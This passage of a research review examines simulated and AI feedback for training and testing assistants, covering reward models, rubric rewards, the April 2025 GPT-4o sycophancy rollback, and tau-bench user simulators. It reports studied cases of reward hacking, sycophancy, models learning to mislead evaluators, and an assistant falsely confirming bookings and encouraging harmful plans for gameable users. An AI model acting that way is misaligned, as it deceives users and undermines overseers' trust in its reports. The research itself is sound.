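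The difference lay mainly in how variable the choices were. Dubois and colleagues found that one annotation differed from the majority of other annotations by the same source 35% of the time for people, 10% for the single prompt and 43% for the noisy pool. When they tested the parts of the design separately, the random flips accounted for most of the overoptimization, and the pool of 13 without flips showed none. Noise can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels. But noise makes the reward model less accurate and therefore easier to overoptimize.

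The 25% noise rate was the lowest they tried that produced the effect. They knew to look for it because their human data showed it. A team with only the GPT-4 choices would have seen steady improvement and had no reason to add noise.

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to compare the resulting assistants with an older OpenAI model. The starting assistant won 44% of these comparisons. After reinforcement learning, the win rate was 55% with human choices, 50% with the single GPT-4 prompt, and 43% with the noisy pool. The simulator that best reproduced the course of human training therefore produced the worst assistant. Realistic noise is useful to researchers comparing methods, but a developer who wants to train directly on simulated choices is better off without it. Human choices still gave the best result, despite being much noisier than GPT-4's. The test was small, with 16 crowdworkers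 and one fairly weak starting model.

### Feedback from AI instead of people

AlpacaFarm's simulated raters were mainly for research, whereas Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI feedback to train an assistant to be harmless. People wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a model applied them, so the developers needed no human labels for harmful answers. The developers wanted to be able to change the aims of training by editing the list, without collecting new labels. They also wanted those aims to be transparent, and a list of principles is easier to read than thousands of individual labels.

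In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) directly compared human and AI feedback, which that work had not done. They gave a large Google model a text and two candidate summaries, had it explain its view of them, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2". Because the order of the candidates influenced the result, they repeated the question with the order reversed and averaged the two results. They then trained one reward model on these probabilities and another on human choices, and used each to train an assistant.

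Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators preferred the two assistants about equally in direct comparisons. They judged 88% of responses harmless from the assistant trained with AI feedback, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the starting model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

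These results are good evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback on such tasks, because people did the final evaluation. The often quoted agreement rates are weaker evidence, since Lee and colleagues tested the AI labels only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, and these are presumably easier. The AI labels matched human choices on 78% of the summary pairs, while people agree with one another on 73 to 77%. On helpful conversation, the best agreement was 69%. Lee and colleagues also warn that training can amplify the labelling model's biases, and they consider trained human experts the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law.

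### Testing reward models

Malik and colleagues' test contains 1,865 prompts, mostly from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must score one correct answer higher than three incorrect ones. The best model they tested in 2025 averaged 84% overall, but only 66% on following precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on this test than on the older RewardBench.

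Malik and colleagues also checked whether scores on their test predicted how useful a reward model would be. The scores did so for best-of-n sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. For reinforcement learning, they only identified the weakest models. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 trained similarly good assistants, and some of the highest-scoring ones gave poor results because they came from a different family of models than the assistant. A fixed set of answers can't show how a reward model will score the new answers that training produces. Tests of individual preferences have a similar weakness. Rankings from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) correlated with results after reinforcement learning at only 0.37, though this was better than the alternatives the paper examined.

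### Rubrics

Another approach replaces the single overall score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A rubric for a medical question might require the answer to name a likely cause and say when to see a doctor. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a maths problem with a known solution as the simplest case, where the rubric has one criterion. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible where nobody can simply check the answer, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes their use for open-ended questions.

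Rubrics are easier to inspect than a reward model, but an assistant can still exploit them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, then had a panel of three leading models mark the same answers. Under the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's marks levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited early in training, and 65% later. Often the criterion had two parts and the answer met only one. With the strong judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21%.

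A better judge didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should include, which are much easier to list than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel's marks on individual criteria against human experts, but the overall verdicts also came from models.

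### Whose preferences the scores represent

A reward model's scores depend partly on the language model it was built from, as well as on people's choices. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about communion, or connection with others. The underlying models already differed in the same way before preference training.

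*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups in American opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Prompting them to represent a particular group wasn't enough to correct such biases. Reward models don't usually score survey options, so the effect on an assistant may be smaller. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that a score represents people in general.

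### Raters who disagree

Even a reward model that fitted its raters perfectly would lose information about them. Suppose three quarters of raters always want the assistant to ask about moving the meeting, and a quarter always want it to cancel the room. The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when asking scores $\log 3$, or about 1.1 points, higher than cancelling. The gap would be the same if every rater were undecided and chose asking 75% of the time. An assistant trained to maximise the score will give everyone the higher-scoring reply. Undecided users would accept either reply, but if users are divided like the first raters, a quarter of them would always have rejected the one they get.

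*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that most disagreements between raters in existing datasets came from causes such as unclear tasks or differing tastes in style, rather than from random error. AlpacaFarm's flipped labels therefore reproduce roughly how much people disagree, but not what they disagree about. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and LLM judges match human ratings less well where raters disagree. They also do worse where people consider two answers about equally good. A reward model may still score those answers far apart, which would train the assistant to favour one of them.

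AI labels are cheaper and more consistent than human labels, and Lee and colleagues' evaluators liked the results just as much. These are strong reasons to use AI labels where nearly everyone would agree after careful reading, for example on whether a summary invents a fact, because most of the variation between raters is then error. They are weaker reasons on questions of taste or values, where consistency may only mean that the same model has given its own answer thousands of times. A large set of such labels can contain less information about users than a small, noisy set from different people.

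Human raters' disagreement is useful only if developers keep it. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared ways of combining ratings when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating lowered the model's toxicity score by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings by 0.039. The two methods that discarded minority judgments before training reduced toxicity least. Averaging may do worse when raters want incompatible things, as in the hotel example. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that pooling judgments into one score determines which valid interpretations of a request can affect training. One alternative, from *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, so that developers can tell from a wide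 range that people may disagree.

A developer could try to restore disagreement by using several AI raters. In AlpacaFarm's pool, however, the largest source of variation was which OpenAI model produced the label. Disagreement in such a pool reflects differences between those models, and there may be no rater in it that answers as the quarter of users who want their room cancelled would.

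## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and feedback from real users

Researchers usually judge simulated raters by how well they match human ones, but ratings from real people can also be a poor guide to what those people want. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, by training it partly on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

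OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and they were asking it for personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier.

### What OpenAI changed and what its tests found

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

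A new signal can have this effect even if the old ones stay the same. Suppose a user describes a quarrel at work, and a frank reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 10%, the frank reply scores 0.7 points higher overall. If the weight is 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and training makes such replies more common.

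Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a new model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage patterns with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the new model. But the A/B test relied partly on the thumbs signal, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem with that signal. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it.

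OpenAI also has experts try out each new model. According to OpenAI, these experts didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were concerned about the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed these impressions against the test results and launched the model because users had liked it.

Press reports describe a clearer warning. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites four employees as saying that users preferred a candidate version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found HH too sycophantic. Whichever account is right, a few experts' impressions were a better guide than the ratings of many users.

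OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made it clear that the model was too flattering. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback therefore helped to expose the problem as well as to cause it. Users can explain in a written complaint that the model is too flattering, but they can't do so with a thumbs-down.

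Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it intended to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

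OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much that signal contributed. Research outside the company provides better evidence that such ratings can mislead.

### Ratings given before the outcome is known

People usually rate advice as soon as they have read it, before they know how following it will turn out. Suppose the hotel guest asks whether she will get her money back if she cancels, and the true chance is 40%. If the assistant assures her that she will, she may be pleased and click thumbs-up. If the hotel later refuses the refund, the developer may already have trained on her rating.

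Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe this problem as a difference between two expected values. Let $U(s)$ be how good an outcome $s$ is for the user. In simplified form, an immediate rating reflects

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ stands for the user's beliefs about the outcome at the end of the conversation. The user's real prospects are the same average taken over the actual probabilities. If a refund is worth 1 to the guest and losing the money is worth −1, her real prospects are 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but after the false assurance she expects 1. An assistant trained on her ratings can score higher by improving either her prospects or her beliefs about them, and a false assurance is often easier to produce than a better outcome.

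### Evaluators who wanted the right answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human judgments makes a model better at convincing people when it is wrong. People evaluated small models before and after this training. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students who could program in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

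For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

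| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the first reward, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

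The trained reading model still made up evidence, but it did so more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on those of the earlier models, so they hadn't put in less effort.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the problem came from using a reward that imitated human judgment, not from reinforcement learning itself. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, but ChatGPT users are unlikely to spend even three minutes checking an answer before giving it a thumbs up or down.

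### Whether people prefer flattering answers

Wen and colleagues' evaluators wanted the right answer, but people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel may also want it to take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

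Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) specify in a preprint that they tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The April update therefore worsened an existing tendency.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each talked with GPT-4o for eight turns about a conflict from their own life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in roughly half of the conversations, and as unreasonable and unacceptable in the rest.

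People who talked to the agreeing version were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the other experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, read a reply and wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read a disagreeing reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an agreeing one. Participants trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much.

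These experiments compared agreement with condemnation. Participants may have liked balanced advice even more than agreement, but the experiments had no neutral version to test this because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. In the conversations about real conflicts, nobody knew who had been at fault, so participants who became more certain they were right may have been correct.

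Some people who rate flattery highly are probably getting what they want. But participants often described the agreeing model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that they valued it partly for an independent opinion that it didn't give them. They also rated it straight after the conversation, before they knew what would happen to the friendship or family tie they had discussed. A developer who trained on those ratings would have favoured the version that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

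### Targeting a few susceptible users

An average rating can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Over several rounds, they collected new conversations and trained the model towards those with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

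In one setting, the assistant tried to make a booking and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, and the assistant learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to support users' harmful plans, such as taking drugs, when this earned a thumbs-up.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated therapy users "gameable", meaning that they could give harmful answers good ratings. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This happened even when the gameable users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

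Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original. A developer who looked only at average ratings might have seen an improvement, because the gameable users were happy too. This risk is lower with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, while users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

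Williams and colleagues also used an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it only changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather.

No real users took part, and the researchers designed the simulated ratings to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would rate such answers highly, only what training can do if a few would. Simulated users were a sensible choice for that purpose, because it would be hard to justify using real vulnerable people to test whether a chatbot learns to encourage drug use.

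### Showing raters simulated consequences

If people misjudge advice because they don't know its consequences, a developer could ask them to rate it after the consequences are known. But this is slow, and some people would suffer the bad outcomes first. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater before the rating, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS).

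Liang and colleagues ran their main test in a simulated online shop. A customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution chooses between three models whose features only the chatbot can see. With immediate feedback, the customer talks to the chatbots of two shops, decides what to buy and says which shop gave better service. With hindsight feedback, the customer learns whether the purchase has the required feature before comparing the service. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, simulated the customer and the outcomes. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

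They used a utility score to measure how well a purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores about 0.77.

After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, a Llama-2 chatbot had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight, utility was 0.18. Liang and colleagues then had 200 real people shop with chatbots based on Llama-3, one trained each way:

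| Result with real shoppers | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. A developer with only the ratings in the first row would have had no reason to choose the honest chatbot.

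Both chatbots had learned from simulated customers, so the study doesn't directly compare human feedback with simulated hindsight. In ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, the simulated preferences matched the majority of 30 people every time. This is encouraging, but a simulator that disagreed with the majority in 10% of cases would still pass such a check about 35% of the time.

The method can tolerate some errors in the simulation. The simulator can predict what happens after a purchase without reading the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve its score by misleading it. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own, much smaller model as the simulator, the predictions were less accurate, but utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

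They also calculate how much a rater can miss because the simulation stops after $N$ steps. The error in comparing two assistants is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible rewards in one step, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the rewards differ by at most 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But this covers only events after the simulation ends. It assumes that the rater has seen the right outcomes up to that point.

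In the shop, the simulator could easily get the outcome right because a table listed each product's features. No such table exists when someone asks whether to confront a friend, so the simulator would have to predict how the friend will react. In the Columbia study, digital twins showed more trust in others than the people they represented did. If simulated friends are similarly too forgiving, hindsight will make confrontation look better than it is, and the assistant will learn to recommend it. Training would then exploit the simulator's mistakes instead of the user's. On a standard test of sycophancy, which measures how far a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, hindsight training improved the score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667.

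Simulated hindsight is therefore most useful for advice whose results a developer can check or predict well, such as whether a product meets a requirement. For personal advice, developers would need at least some real follow-up to learn whether the simulated consequences resemble what happens to people. They could ask the hotel guest after her trip whether cancelling the room had been the right decision. Her answer would be better evidence of what she wanted than an immediate thumbs-up, but it would come too late to give the assistant permission to cancel.

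## Simulated customers in the τ-bench agent test

A company can test an AI agent on a language model that plays the customer before letting the agent deal with real customers like the hotel guest. *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"), published by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), is a widely used test of this kind. Two research teams have since repeated the test with real people as the customers, which gives unusually direct evidence of what changes when a model plays the customer instead.

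### How the test works

In τ-bench, the agent works for a fictional online shop or airline. It has a written policy on matters such as refunds and baggage, and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or reservations. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent can't see. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. The test has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

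In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants the one that saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The simulated customer's instruction also describes her as in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent passes if the bottle's return to the right credit card is the only change in the database and its messages contain both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until it allowed only one correct final database state, so a program can grade the result without anyone judging the conversation.

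The grade depends very little on the steps the agent took. The shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that returns the bottle without asking can still pass. That agent has correctly predicted what Mei Davis would agree to, and it gets the same score as one that got her permission.

In 2024 the simulated customer cost about 23 cents per conversation. It can make the same request many times without remembering the last attempt, which no human tester could do. Yao and colleagues used these repeated requests to measure the agents' consistency. GPT-4o, the best agent at the time, solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its average chance of solving a task all eight times in eight attempts was below 25%.

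### The User-Sim Index

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, giving 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2, which also served 31 simulated customers, of which 27 were general models and four were fine-tuned to imitate users or human behaviour. After each conversation, participants answered a survey about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again.

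To summarise how closely a simulator matches people, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each combines several simple counts, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If $M$ is the simulator's figure on one count and $H$ is the people's, their similarity is

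$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

Equal figures score 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48.

The fifth score concerns outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with the simulator, $p_{\text{sim}}$, and with people, $p_{\text{human}}$, at each level $b$. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks $n_b$ at each level out of $N$ in total:

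$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|p_{\text{sim}}(b) - p_{\text{human}}(b)\right|$$

An error of 0.1 gives a score of 90. For the sixth score, the model rates the conversations using the same survey as the participants, and the score is lower the more its ratings differ from theirs.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
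| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

The figures for people measure how well different groups of participants matched one another, so 92.7 is a realistic ceiling. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators. More capable models were not generally better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. The fine-tuned models scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

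The index can mislead because it averages six very different measures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3 because it didn't write or react like people. A company that only wants to estimate its agent's success rate might reasonably prefer Claude to DeepSeek-V3.1. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the human conversations and likewise found that the most human-sounding simulators were not always the ones that reproduced the agent's real successes and failures.

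### Cooperative customers

Simulators resembled people least in how they wrote. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, and people did in 7.3% of theirs.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave nothing more until the agent asked again. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and volunteered that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and the payment method in a single message, and thanked the agent. GPT-4o took three turns, and the person took eight.

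Another customer wanted to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent found the wrong reservation. When it asked for confirmation of the changes, the human participant answered "No" and then twice "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for the confusion and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong reservation. Zhou and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens. But an agent tested only on customers this cooperative would seldom face a refusal.

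The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A company that relied on the most favourable simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations and get about 36. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer everything, tolerate errors and never get properly annoyed.

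That explanation is plausible, but results from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) complicate it. The paper tested seven simulators with GPT-5.5 as the agent. When the simulated customer gave details too early instead of waiting, the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation, but its success rate was on average 4 points lower. Volunteering details may therefore explain little of the higher success rate.

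In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), the second team to repeat τ-bench with people, examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with a simulated customer. The customer was mainly responsible for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those in simulation, and the agent for 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. The team attributes the customers' larger share of failures with people to the ambiguity and misunderstanding that people naturally bring. That surely explains some of the difference, but some probably comes from participants who misread or only partly followed a script, which customers with real problems don't have. The 14-point gap may therefore overstate how much worse the agent would do with real customers.

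### Satisfied customers and official failures

The models also rated the agent too highly. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. It rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale of how human-like the agent felt, a gap of 55% of the scale's range. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the range, and it also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again. But it gave slightly lower ratings than the participants did for whether the agent had completed the task.

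The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's official grades. They judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations to be successful, and 33% of the passed ones to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

When the customer and the official grade disagree about a failure, either may be wrong, so the 70.6% figure is not the grade's error rate. Some failures are unfair, because the customer may have accepted a reasonable solution that the task's designers hadn't foreseen, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. But customers can't see the database, so one who thanks the agent for a refund may not know that it went to the wrong card. The disagreement over passes is also ambiguous, since an agent can pass by correctly refusing something the policy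 forbids, which leaves the customer without what she wanted.

The database check can show whether the refund went to the card named in the instruction, but only the customer can say whether she would come back. The simulated ratings on that point were among the least accurate.

### Differences between groups of users

All participants in Zhou and colleagues' study lived in the United States, and 89% mainly spoke English. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most of the groups they compared. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions so that participants would write as themselves.

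The first test measured how much the choice of simulator matters. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the customer changed, but a gap of nearly 9 points between two agents would look like a clear improvement.

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people on three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had solved in none of five simulated runs to tasks it had solved in all five. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, and it was 45.2% with American participants. The difference was only 4.8 points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and with 39.0% on tasks it had solved in 60% of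 simulated runs. The average gap across levels was 15.1 points.

Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance, because five runs is a small sample. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time. This doesn't explain the large overestimate on the moderately difficult tasks.

The largest differences were between White Americans who mostly use Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly use African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second's. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap between simulated and real results was also larger for AAVE speakers, averaging 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.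 Among people aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for AAVE speakers, though the latter group had only 22 people.

The other countries' participants were all between 18 and 34, so the fairest comparison uses Americans of the same age:

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
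| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The study also can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between Black and White Americans, because it defined the two American groups by both race and dialect.

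The conversations show no obvious reason why the agent served AAVE speakers worse. They wrote about as many words per message as speakers of Standard American English (12.4 and 12.6) and were polite about equally often (19.7% and 19.1% of messages). Yet the agent chose the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of AAVE speakers' tasks and 25.2% of the other group's. A developer could match a simulator's average message length and politeness to those of real people and still miss this problem. According to *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), Chen has also found that simulated customers understate real differences between groups.

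### Prompts that make simulators more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated customers less polite and forthcoming by changing the prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
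| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

Overall, the simulator became less like people. Its politeness and early disclosure moved closer to the human figures, but it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. It also showed less emotion than before, even though it was instructed to show frustration.

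Seshadri and colleagues had similarly mixed results. When they told the simulated customer to use polite words sparingly, the gap between simulated and real outcomes shrank for AAVE speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but grew for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical name and a home city from each country reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) tried four fixed types of difficult customer on τ-bench's tasks. Emotional customers and those who go off on tangents scored lower on the User-Sim Index than the standard simulator. Only the type that writes in fragments scored higher, which fits the finding that real customers' messages are often very short.

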